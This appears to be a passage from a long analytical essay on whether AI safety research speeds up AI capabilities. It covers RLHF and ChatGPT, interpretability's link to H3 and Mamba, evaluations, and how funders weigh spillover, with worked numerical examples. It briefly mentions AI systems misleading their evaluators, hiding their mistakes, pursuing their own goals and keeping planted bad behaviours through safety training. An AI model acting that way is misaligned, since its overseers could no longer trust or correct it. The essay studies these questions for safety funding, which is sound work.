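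In their method, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If it assigns the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If two clips have equal predicted rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring clip's chance to 73%. The system practises earning high predicted rewards while the person judges new clips, and those judgments keep the reward model up to date. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

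Christiano and five coauthors worked on the project, and each experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of a person's time. They cited more than a dozen earlier papers on learning from human ratings or preferences, and described their main contribution as making the idea work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks.

OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of its answers to the same request. The team used the rankings to train a reward model, then trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Training the largest version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, on the examples and then with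 the reward model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

That 2% had a disproportionately large effect on users. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers at least, aligning existing models was "more cost-effective than training larger models", so a safety team had in effect shown the industry a cheap way to improve its models.

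InstructGPT also brought safety gains. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful. But it did not improve significantly on tests of bias, and it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

InstructGPT at first scored lower than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, and the team changed the training to recover most of the loss. RLHF mainly made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use, so any large spillover had to come indirectly, from the money and attention that a more useful product attracts.

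### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

The money and attention came with ChatGPT, a free chatbot that OpenAI trained with RLHF and released in November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. That month, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his decision to work on the method. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was his main critic in the comments.

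Christiano argued that imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that other companies would have adopted RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. Habryka answered that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He added that no company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF programme in the meantime, apart from Anthropic, which had many of the same people.

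In Christiano's view, ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was a free, convenient chatbot and because the public hadn't noticed how far language models had come. He thought people would have noticed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out.

In their exchange under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka and Christiano were closer than they first seemed. Habryka put all AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so his figure of $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was happy to accept. They still disagreed about how much time the increase saved.

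| Who made the guess | What it covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020, on RLHF and early language models | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |

Habryka's figure is higher mainly because he expected much of the new money to go directly towards building general AI and saw some chance that ChatGPT had made competition between companies far more intense. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

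Even Christiano's lowest guess counts against the small-share argument. A speedup of a few days over that period is a few tenths of a per cent. In a field of 10,000 researchers, the round number used earlier, an equal share for one person would be 0.01%, so his guess is tens of times larger than a headcount would suggest. He put himself among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most, though not among the top ten.

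Commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* looked for evidence of what would have happened without RLHF. OpenAI had released two similar models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and only the later one used full RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. But others noted that the models may have used different training data, and that the earlier one had learned from answers that human reviewers rated highly. Comparing them therefore tested two ways of using human feedback and couldn't show how a model would perform without any.

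Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, seemed to be a better test, though neither comparison settles the matter. It behaved so erratically in early 2023 that Habryka considered it commercially unviable, and one well-informed guess was that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Sydney is still some evidence that avoiding embarrassing answers was harder without RLHF than Christiano believed.

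### Was RLHF worth it?

At an acceleration weight of 10, four to eight weeks of spillover would cancel out 40 to 80 weeks of the whole safety field's work. A few days of spillover would cancel out about a month. Christiano would use a much lower weight for the years when he worked on RLHF.

He argues that RLHF research benefited safety because researchers need simple solutions before they can study harder problems. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgements. More ambitious proposals, such as having two AI systems debate before a human judge, rely on the same components. RLHF also makes it easier to produce realistic examples of a system misleading its evaluators.

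One participant in the discussion, who had worked on such follow-up methods, was less sure that starting early had helped. Most of the methods didn't work well with GPT-3 and seemed to work only with later models. The participant had expected them to work with models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need, and concluded that safety researchers could have worked on something else while waiting for others to develop RLHF.

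If that is right, redundancy reduces the benefit as well as the spillover. Another critic went further and argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference at all. Christiano replied that doing things sooner "matters a lot", and that this is the main effect of most science and engineering. His reply is correct, but it also applies to the harm from spillover.

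*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* treats RLHF as both alignment and capability work, and describes critics as objecting that it produces too little alignment progress for the acceleration it causes. Comparing the two is the right approach, but nobody has estimated how far RLHF advanced safety research, and guesses at how far it accelerated capabilities range from days to months. This makes it hard to call RLHF a clear mistake or a clear success.

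ChatGPT's release should also be counted separately from the research. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention. Christiano thought critics should object to companies that deliberately create excitement about their products, not to safety research that makes the products work better. A funder in 2017 could hardly have foreseen a free chatbot five years later, but it could have foreseen that companies would want a cheap way to make AI do what customers ask.

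Four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than Habryka's highest figure for the entire world's AI investment in 2023. We can still only guess how much of the growth in spending ChatGPT caused and how much would have come a few months later anyway.

### Interpretability and new model designs

Interpretability researchers study how AI models work internally. Their findings could help people detect a model that is deceiving them, but might also show engineers how to build a better one. The clearest example of such spillover concerns an alternative to the transformer, the design behind almost all leading language models.

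A transformer uses attention to compare each word with all the earlier ones. This works well, but the computation required grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its computation grows much more slowly. For years, though, such models were worse at language than transformers.

Interpretability researchers at Anthropic found parts of transformers that they named induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the same word will follow it again. The researchers argued that these heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from the text it is given.

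In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) turned this finding into a test. They gave small models a string of symbols and asked them to recall what had come after a particular marker. They also borrowed a related test from other work, in which the models had to give the value paired with a key. For example, after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", the answer is 2. Existing state space models did badly, so the team designed a new layer, H3, that stores earlier symbols and compares them with the current one.

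They then trained larger models on ordinary web text. The table gives each model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of words its prediction is split between, so lower is better.

| Design | Score on the marker test | Perplexity without attention | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 24.9 | Not given |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
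| H3 | 100% | 21.0 | 19.6 |

A transformer of the same size scored 100% on the test and had a perplexity of 20.6. H3 therefore nearly matched the transformer by itself, and beat it once the team put back two attention layers. But an older design with two attention layers did almost as well. When both designs had these layers, the part of H3 inspired by interpretability improved perplexity by only 0.2.

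The post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* called H3 the first real example of a danger that had seemed theoretical, and noted that a later design, Hyena, also drew on research on induction heads. Its author still doubted that this kind of architecture would become the state of the art or bring advanced AI much nearer. Dan Hendrycks, who proposed the safety-capabilities ratio in a paper with Mazeika, similarly said that he could not name a time when interpretability research had made a leading model more accurate.

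Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, later combined H3's design with another standard component and made what the model remembers depend on its input. They used the induction heads task as one of two examples to explain why this matters. Their model with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as similar transformers.

Hybrids are now an established family of language models. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied several, including Nemotron-H and Granite-H, in *The Key Handoff*. In Nemotron-H, only four of the 28 layers that pass information between words use attention. On one set of puzzles that required combining two facts, those four layers accounted for 95% of the step from the intermediate clue to the answer. So even in these models, most of the recall that H3 was meant to provide still comes from attention.

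Hendrycks's statement may therefore still be true of the very best models, whose designs companies mostly keep secret, but one can no longer safely say that nothing came of the connection. Interpretability's contribution is much less clear, because Gu and Dao had been working on state space models since at least 2020, and they or their colleagues might well have found a similar test on their own. No one seems to have published an estimate of how many weeks interpretability saved, but given the small difference between the two hybrids, a low figure seems more likely than a high one.

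### Has interpretability done more for safety?

In the discussion of the case study, one critic accepted that interpretability had rarely led to lasting improvements in capabilities, but said it had led to just as few improvements in alignment. The critic could name only one new alignment method, activation addition, in which researchers steer a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal state. More papers had tried to use interpretability for capabilities than for alignment.

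The critic thought this was because Anthropic had studied transformers in general, whereas the researchers behind activation addition had set out to understand models' values. General knowledge helps capabilities research more, because that field has more people and easier problems. The critic therefore recommended studying what models value and publishing less about how they work.

A defender thought it unfair to judge exploratory research by whether it had solved a particular problem, because its purpose is to understand models well enough to handle dangers nobody has thought of yet. Another participant pointed out that a workable idea could be worth a great deal to safety research if it has none, but may be worth little to capabilities researchers if they already have many ways to make progress.

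This last argument is good, but it depends on having a workable idea for alignment. Until there was one, the field's spillover and its practical safety benefit both looked small, and the ratio between two small, uncertain quantities could have been almost anything. One researcher also warned against concluding much from H3 either way, because so few ideas for better designs work that we can learn little from any one case, yet a single idea that does work could have a very large effect.

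### Tests that suggest what to build

Evaluations measure what AI systems can do, including whether they could cause serious harm. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals, a small group that later became METR, tested whether the model could act by itself in dangerous ways. OpenAI described the tests in GPT-4's system card, a public document about the model's risks.

Within weeks, a developer released AutoGPT, a free program that let GPT-4 set itself tasks and carry them out one after another. According to one account on a forum, AutoGPT's authors got the idea from reading the system card. The account's writer guessed that this made a difference of at most a few weeks, because many other people were already building similar tools, such as the software library LangChain.

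That guess is plausible but probably too high as a measure of spillover. Releasing one agent program three weeks early doesn't bring advanced AI forward by three weeks, since an agent's abilities depend mostly on the model inside it and how the developer trained that model. There is also little evidence that the card inspired AutoGPT at all.

The benefit of such tests depends on what people do with the results. Suppose a test speeds up AI by three weeks but has a 20% chance of persuading a government to pass a law that delays dangerous AI by six months. The expected delay from the law is about five weeks, so the net effect is a delay of about two weeks. If the chance is only 10%, the net effect is a speedup of a few days. These numbers are invented, but they show why evaluators care so much about whether officials read their reports.

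A more recent critic says that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, underestimates how much METR speeds up progress. The critic worries more broadly that people who think independently about advanced AI show everyone else what comes next, and often go on to build it. METR's best-known measurements track the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Publishing them can warn the public, but companies can also adopt them as targets.

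Nobody has measured the spillover from evaluations. But Anthropic evidently believes that evaluators' findings can help its rivals, since it removed much of the evidence from METR's October 2026 report for that reason. Such redactions may be a remedy, because METR could still publish its conclusions. However, outsiders can't check those conclusions as thoroughly.

### AI companies founded by people worried about AI

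The largest possible spillover comes from people rather than papers. Worries about AI risk helped motivate some founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2017 RLHF paper shows how closely safety research and these companies are connected. Its authors include Shane Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind, and Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who went on to co-found Anthropic.

One forum critic argued that the effort to recruit people to work on existential risks has probably done much more harm than good so far, if these companies count as its results. That effort consisted largely of essays, conversations, conferences and modest grants, while Anthropic alone now has operating expenses of $17.5 billion in a quarter.

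This objection also applies to estimates, including Christiano's, that treat safety researchers as a small part of the AI workforce, because they leave out the founding of companies. In another discussion, a critic said that OpenAI and Anthropic account for a huge proportion of the last decade's progress, and that any estimate without them will be badly wrong.

Habryka and others reply that anyone who counts the companies among the safety movement's harms must also count the movement's benefits. They argue that without the movement, the world might have built advanced AI only slightly later and understood the dangers far less well. People now turn to the movement for advice partly because its members were worried about AI long before there was money in it.

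The way credit is assigned can turn a net gain into a net loss, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the movement brought dangerous AI forward by 12 months and safety work forward by 24. At a weight of 1, that is a net gain of 12 months. A critic who blames the movement for all 12 months of acceleration but credits it with only a tenth of the safety gain, arguing that other people did most of the work, gets a net loss of 9.6 months. Applying the tenth to both gives a net gain of 1.2 months.

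Consistent accounting doesn't guarantee a good result. At a weight of 10, the same movement would have lost eight years. The reply shows only that the critic hasn't finished the calculation, and supporters haven't either.

Credit is hard to divide in any case. When Habryka attributed $10 billion of investment to ChatGPT, Christiano objected that GPT-3, Google's decisions, the transformer and much else must have mattered too, and that such claims would add up to far more than there was to explain. He later noticed that this isn't quite right. If annual investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each shift it by $10 billion, because their ups and downs partly cancel:

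√(100 × 10²) = 100

Many people can therefore be right in saying that they made a large difference. As with Parfit's miners, the difference each made depends on what would have happened without them, which is very hard to know for whole companies. Google's researchers invented the transformer without any particular concern for safety, so advanced language models would surely have come without OpenAI. But Google was slow to scale them up, and OpenAI did so first with GPT-3. OpenAI did this deliberately, not as a side effect of safety research, although recruiting the people who made the decision may still count as spillover from the programmes that brought them in.

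Defenders of recruitment also think the past is a poor guide here. When few researchers took general AI seriously, the safety movement supplied a large fraction of those who did. Now that every leading company is trying to build it, one more recruit adds much less. A sceptic answers that most researchers still follow fashion, and that Anthropic caught up with its older rivals partly because its staff took self-improving AI more seriously than others did. If so, a programme that attracts unusually original people could still have a large spillover. Habryka's side of the debate suggests checking whether a programme sends these people into jobs that reward building more powerful systems or jobs that reward helping others understand what is happening.

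### Why budgets miss these effects

RLHF shows how a cheap project's spillover can exceed the ceiling in the small-share argument. Once six authors had shown that the method worked, OpenAI could apply it to a model whose training had cost far more than the original project, and other companies could copy it from a published paper.

A founder has a similar but larger effect, since investors supply nearly all the money. Publicity can cost even less. OpenAI's decision to make ChatGPT free changed how much Google and Microsoft chose to spend, even though it did not require a better model. The original project's share of capability spending would not have been a useful warning in any of these cases.

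The budget would not have given a useful estimate of the safety benefit either. Papers, people and public attention spread safety ideas just as easily, so a budget can understate both the benefit and the capability spillover. Influence can also be much weaker than it looks. In interpretability, it is easy to trace H3 back to Anthropic's work but hard to show that the connection improved today's models.

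### Famous cases are a biased sample

People discuss RLHF because it became part of ChatGPT. They rarely write about the spillover of alignment papers that no company used, though there must be far more of those. Averaging the famous cases would therefore greatly exaggerate the spillover of a typical project, but a few exceptional projects may still account for most of the total.

The bias runs in both directions. Spillover goes unrecorded when engineers use an idea from a safety paper without citing it. Safety benefits are even easier to overlook, because a prevented accident leaves nothing to study, while a successful product has users and revenue to count.

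A fairer test would start from a list of safety projects compiled before their results were known, such as every grant a foundation made in 2017. Researchers could then trace what each project contributed to safety and to capabilities, including the many that contributed nothing to either. They would still have to guess what would have happened without each project, but they would know how common projects like RLHF are.

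## How do funders estimate capability spillover per unit of safety benefit?

Funders have to choose projects years before anyone knows whether companies will use the results, as they did with RLHF but not with many other papers. Two important funders of AI safety research, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), give no number in their published documents for the spillover they expect or would accept. Coefficient Giving mostly asks applicants about safety benefit. The NSF once excluded some projects that resembled ordinary capability work, but it set no ratio. Other funders, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, the UK AI Security Institute and the British research agency ARIA, may handle spillover differently.

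### What Coefficient Giving asks applicants

In 2025 Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* lists 21 research areas, which staff chose with help from technical advisers. Applicants first sent a 300-word summary, and staff decided which ideas to investigate. For small grants, staff would usually need only a fuller proposal and a short video call.

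Open Philanthropy told applicants that it might ask how their work related to two dangers: that AI agents of roughly human ability would develop their own goals, and that today's safety methods would fail on far more capable systems. Both questions are about safety benefit. The overview and application instructions contain no matching question about capabilities. The small-share argument has the opposite gap, because it omits safety benefit.

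Open Philanthropy's choice of topics may still have reduced spillover. Many of the areas it most wanted to fund involve looking for failures, such as testing whether standard safety training removes a bad behaviour that researchers have planted in a model. A company would probably learn less about building a stronger model from such a test than from a new training method. Open Philanthropy also set a high bar for proposals to design new, more transparent kinds of language model, where a discovery could spread as H3 did. But it set the same high bar for purely conceptual work on AI risk, so spillover probably wasn't the reason.

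A separate call, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on capability evaluations, sets five conditions for new tests of AI agents: they must be relevant to global catastrophic risks, measure what agents can do, measure what they are supposed to measure, be difficult, and follow good scientific practice. None of the five conditions addresses spillover, although companies can easily adopt a difficult test of agents as a target. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals excludes two kinds of proposals, those with little relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI and those that fit another of its AI calls better.

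Staff may well discuss spillover in private, but they don't have much time for it. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post, a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. At $2 million per grant, that is 15 to 50 decisions a year, with five to 17 working days for each. Staff also have to review the proposal, the budget and the applicant's record in that time, so a detailed study of spillover is realistic only for a few grants.

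### NSF's exclusion rule

An exclusion rule takes much less time. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years, in about 18 grants of up to $1.5 million each. NSF ran the programme with Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation Good Ventures. The programme followed a year of negotiation, according to the forum post that announced it, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*. NSF judged proposals through its usual merit review and barred employees of the two foundations from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators.

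NSF required applicants to define safety precisely for the system they were studying and explain how they would test for it. It would not consider projects that made a system safer mainly by improving ordinary measures of performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

One reader took this to mean that NSF had excluded all research with high capability spillover. Another objected that the rule covers only work that makes a system safer by making it less incompetent. A project could still qualify if it made a model more aware of its own situation, or produced insights into how models work that were more useful for capabilities than for safety.

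The objection is correct, and past cases show how much it matters. NSF explicitly invited research on the internal logic of trained models, the kind that inspired H3. RLHF would probably have qualified too, because InstructGPT's safety gains weren't a by-product of better results on standard language tests.

NSF's rule therefore depends on how a project improves safety, and a project can pass it with any amount of spillover. The rule is more useful for avoiding redundancy, since companies already work hard to improve accuracy on standard tasks.

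### Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's best-known grant to an organisation that advances capabilities was $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. He and one other board member were to oversee its work on safety and governance.

In its published reasons for the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work then aimed to advance the state of the art. It saw this largely as an advantage, because it wanted to be closely involved with one of the few organisations that were trying to build transformative AI, employed top researchers and were pushing the field forward. It expected such organisations to make safety research more respectable and to shape policy if transformative AI seemed near. The case for the grant depended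 mainly on this partnership and much less on what OpenAI would do with the money.

Open Philanthropy did not estimate how much the $30 million would speed up OpenAI or the field. It planned to ask later whether the partnership had changed anything at OpenAI, whether OpenAI was still a leading group and whether the two organisations still agreed about the risks. Before any renewal, it would also ask whether OpenAI seemed to be "a significant positive force" for reducing those risks. That question could cover spillover, but Open Philanthropy didn't explain how it would count it.

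Even a rough estimate would have shown how much safety benefit the board seat needed to produce. Suppose the grant was responsible for 1% (an invented figure) of the acceleration that ChatGPT later caused. Christiano's and Habryka's guesses for that acceleration ranged from one to 16 weeks, so the grant's share would be between 1.7 and 27 hours. At an acceleration weight of 10, Karnofsky's influence would have had to bring safety work forward by between 17 hours and 11 days.

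The 1% estimate could be far too high, because OpenAI had other large sources of money. If another donor would have replaced the $30 million, the grant bought a board seat with almost no spillover. The estimate could also be too low if the money or the endorsement helped OpenAI grow when it was still small. A funder in 2017 could not have predicted ChatGPT, but it could have asked what OpenAI would do with an extra $10 million a year and whether OpenAI would get that money without the grant.

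The people making the judgement also had close ties to the recipient. Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, and that OpenAI's staff had reviewed the page before publication. The ties make a written estimate more valuable, because outsiders could have checked it without trusting anyone's impartiality, though they don't show that the grant was a mistake.

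### Is the ratio "extremely favorable" for talent programmes?

Asya Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and funds many of the programmes that bring people into AI safety, such as MATS, university groups and career advice. In a 2026 forum comment, posted as abergal, Bergal compared how much such programmes add to the pool of people working on catastrophic risks with how much they speed up AI capabilities. Bergal expected this ratio to "look extremely favorable" for most programmes.

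Bergal gave no number for either the safety benefit or the capability spillover. The judgement comes from someone who has seen many of these programmes but is also on the team that funds them. Most of the evidence Bergal has published concerns the benefit. The main evidence in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) is a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Sixty per cent listed a programme or organisation that the team was funding as one of the four main influences on their careers, and 25% listed a university group.

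Bergal warns that the team found some respondents through the organisations it was assessing, and that people may have thought of those organisations because they knew who was running the survey. Estimating spillover from the survey is also difficult because it would seldom have reached people who joined a university safety group and then took a job making models more capable. The survey can show that programmes helped to produce safety researchers, but not how many capability researchers they also produced.

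Bergal also says such programmes can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas to the public, alienating people who might have been sympathetic, or giving influence to people who make the field worse. These examples don't include faster progress in capabilities, though Bergal doesn't present the list as complete.

Records of what participants do afterwards come closer to measuring the ratio. In one set of figures for MATS, 49% of alumni were working on alignment or on controlling AI systems, another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities. Excluding the independent researchers, about 35 alumni worked on safety for each one working on capabilities. A MATS staff member has given a lower ratio of 8 to 1, based on following alumni over time.

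The same staff member thought that a programme would break even if it produced one typical safety researcher for every 100 capability researchers, and that one for every 10 wasn't a crazy estimate. At 8 safety researchers to 1 capability researcher, MATS would be at 800 or 80 times the break-even ratio, which is extremely favorable. But in Gooen and Shovelain's example, a project needs 10 units of safety work for each unit of capability work. If people on both sides are equally productive, 35 to 1 passes that test and 8 to 1 fails. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the break-even ratio, which better records of participants' careers won't settle.

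Headcounts also don't account for what people would have done otherwise. In 2023 MATS reported that its typical participant was a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and that only 10% were undergraduates. It concluded that most would have worked in AI anyway. If so, an alumnus who takes a capabilities job may add little spillover, and one who moves from capabilities to safety slightly slows capabilities work.

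MATS had also tried to deter people who only wanted a career in AI by paying much less than a typical participant could earn as an industry intern, and by requiring serious thought about AI safety in its application. Coefficient Giving could ask other programmes to do the same, since this costs little and doesn't require estimating spillover.

The job titles need checking as well. The team that built InstructGPT would count as safety researchers in any such survey, although critics consider RLHF one of the largest sources of spillover so far. To test Bergal's claim, a funder could list everyone a programme accepted in a given year, including those who dropped out of contact, and check what each person actually worked on.

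### Checklists for reviewers

Guest and colleagues recommend that governments and foundations ask of every alignment project they consider how much it would reduce the risks of accidents and misuse, how much it might increase them, and what the funder could do about any increase. They suggest consulting outside experts and appointing people to look for ways the project could backfire.

They also distinguish several routes by which alignment work can speed up capabilities:

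- It makes existing AI systems more useful, and people use those systems to build better ones.
- It leads to a discovery that capability researchers can use.
- Somebody deliberately diverts resources meant for alignment to capability work.
- It makes more people want to build powerful AI.

A reviewer who asks only about discoveries useful for capabilities would catch a case like H3 but miss most of the harm that critics attribute to RLHF, which came from the interest and investment that followed ChatGPT. Talent programmes add a version of the third route, since people, like other resources, can move into capabilities work.

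Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper also contains a worksheet for researchers. They have to explain how their project improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and describe a way it could hasten dangerous AI. They also have to state whether it contributes to any of a long list of general aims, including reasoning, planning, efficiency and following clear instructions.

The last item on that list would have flagged InstructGPT. The paper's main recommendation, to avoid gains in general capabilities, might not have, because InstructGPT became more useful to customers without a matching rise in its standard test scores. A checklist can therefore reveal a route to capability spillover that test scores miss.

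Checklists don't measure the size of the spillover, though. A researcher who admits that a method improves planning "somewhat" gives the funder the direction of the effect, but not whether it speeds up capabilities by a minute or a month. Almost any useful project with AI agents would also match some item on the worksheet. A checklist is most useful for picking out the few applications that deserve a numerical estimate, preferably with someone other than the applicant filling it in.

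### Does a safety score just track general capability?

Funders often judge safety projects by improvements in benchmark scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that these scores can rise just because models become more capable, and *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) later measured how often this happens.

They first gave dozens of language models ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then combined each model's results into one capability score using principal component analysis, a statistical method that weights the tests so that the score captures as much of the difference between models as possible. Finally, they calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability.

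The usual measure for this is Spearman's rank correlation. With n models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 means that there is no overall tendency either way, and −1 means that they are exactly reversed. The table uses five invented models.

| Model | Rank on capability | Rank on safety test A | Rank on safety test B |
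|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 4 |

For test A, the squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. For test B, they add up to 14, so the correlation is 0.3. A company could expect to do well on test A simply by building a more capable model, but a good result on test B would need another explanation.

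Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks, including a popular one for truthfulness, behaved like test A. Others, such as some tests of bias, were much less closely related to capability. More capable models tended to do worse on questions about dangerous knowledge, where a safe model is one that can't answer.

These correlations help a funder estimate counterfactual safety benefit. If scores on a test rise with every new generation of models, a project that raises them may only be achieving what companies would have achieved a few months later. The property being tested can still be important, since truthful models are safer in many situations whatever makes them truthful. But the money will probably do more good on problems that don't shrink as models improve, and more still on those that get worse.

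The method is much less informative about spillover, because it compares benchmarks across existing models, while a funder has to judge a project. One researcher could raise the score on test A without changing general capability, while another could raise the score on test B with a new training technique that every company then copies. To evaluate a particular technique, a funder would need to compare models trained with and without it on both capability and safety tests. Even that comparison would miss spillover from investment and publicity.

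### An estimate for a $2 million project

Funders rarely publish their estimates, so this example is invented. A research group asks for $2 million to develop a method for detecting when an AI agent is hiding its mistakes, and it plans to publish the method.

The funder starts with the safety benefit. It thinks that success would be worth 0.5% of a year's progress in safety, and that the chance of success is 30%:

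0.5% × 0.3 = 0.15%

That is about 13 hours of safety progress, or 0.15% of a year's progress. If the safety field spends $1 billion a year, the project's $2 million is 0.2% of that spending, so the funder expects the project to achieve slightly less per dollar than the field's average.

For capabilities, the funder starts from the project's share of spending. Using a round total of $400 billion a year, the share is 0.0005%. It then multiplies by 10 because published methods spread to companies that paid nothing for them, and by 0.5 because it expects redundancy to remove half of the effect:

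0.0005% × 10 × 0.5 = 0.0025%

This is about 13 minutes of capability progress. At an acceleration weight of 10, the funder needs 0.025% of a year's safety progress, or a little over two hours, to make up for it. The expected safety benefit is six times that amount, so the project passes.

Several of the inputs are little better than guesses, and the table shows what happens when they change one at a time.

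| Assumption | Safety benefit | Spillover, at weight 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.15% | 0.025% | Passes by a factor of 6 |
| Half of the safety benefit is redundant too | 0.075% | 0.025% | Passes by a factor of 3 |
| Capability spending is $100 billion | 0.15% | 0.1% | Passes by a factor of 1.5 |
| Publication spreads the method 100-fold | 0.15% | 0.25% | Fails |

How far the method spreads matters more here than the spending total, which supporters of the small-share argument emphasise. A funder can find evidence that narrows down the total, but the spread could plausibly be below 1 if no company cares about the method, or in the hundreds if it becomes a standard part of training. The project breaks even at a spread of 60.

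In the original estimate, the spread times the redundancy adjustment gives a combined factor of 5, and the project would break even at 30. Past cases offer a rough check on that factor. Christiano's guess about his own work at OpenAI implied an effect tens of times larger than one researcher's equal share, and Habryka's guesses about RLHF imply a much larger effect than that. Even on the lowest guess, a project that turned out like RLHF could therefore fail to break even, unless its safety benefit were also unusually large.

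So the funder should spend its limited time estimating the spread. It could ask engineers at AI companies whether they would use the method if it were free, and for what. A method that only flags hidden mistakes after the agent has finished might interest only a company's safety team. If the same signal could train agents to stop making those mistakes, it would make them more reliable at every task, and a spread of 10 would look much too low.

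The estimate also has to include the chance of an exceptional result. If there is a 95% chance that the spread is 10 and a 5% chance that it is 1,000, the average is 59.5 and the project only just breaks even, although it will probably do more good than harm.

### When limiting publication is worthwhile

A funder worried about large capability spillover can make the grant conditional on the group limiting who sees its results. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some dual-use findings only with groups working to reduce AI risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes.

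Secrecy also reduces the safety benefit, since fewer people can use the method, check it or build on it. Suppose restricting the results cuts the spread by 90% and the safety benefit by a third. The table shows the project's net effect as a share of a year's safety progress, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Spread if published openly | Net effect if published openly | Net effect if restricted |
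|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125% gained | 0.0975% gained |
| 100 | 0.1% lost | 0.075% gained |

The restriction turns a harmful project into a good one at a spread of 100, but at a spread of 10 it does more harm than good, because the group gives up a third of its benefit to avoid a little harm. The two options are equal at a spread of about 22. Requiring all safety research to stay private, or requiring the group to always publish everything, would therefore waste a good deal of useful work.

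The funder has to agree on the restriction before the work begins, because nobody can withdraw a method once companies have read about it. A foundation can do this more easily than an investor in a company that sells defensive AI tools, since the company needs to show customers what its product can do, and some of those customers may be AI developers.

Delaying publication may sacrifice less safety benefit than keeping a method secret permanently. If companies would discover the method on their own within six months, the group could share it with safety researchers immediately and publish it six months later. By then, publication would give the companies little they didn't already have.

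## Where do estimates of the ratio break down?

An estimate like the one for the $2 million project can mislead a funder even when every input is reasonable. Sometimes collecting more data fixes the problem. In other cases the funder is combining the numbers wrongly, or hasn't decided what to count, and needs a different decision rule.

### Averaging ratios

Suppose a project's safety benefit is 1 unit. Its capability spillover will probably be only 0.01 units, but there is a 5% chance that companies adopt the method widely and the spillover is 5. The ratio of benefit to spillover is then either 100 or 0.2, and the average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

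0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 95.01

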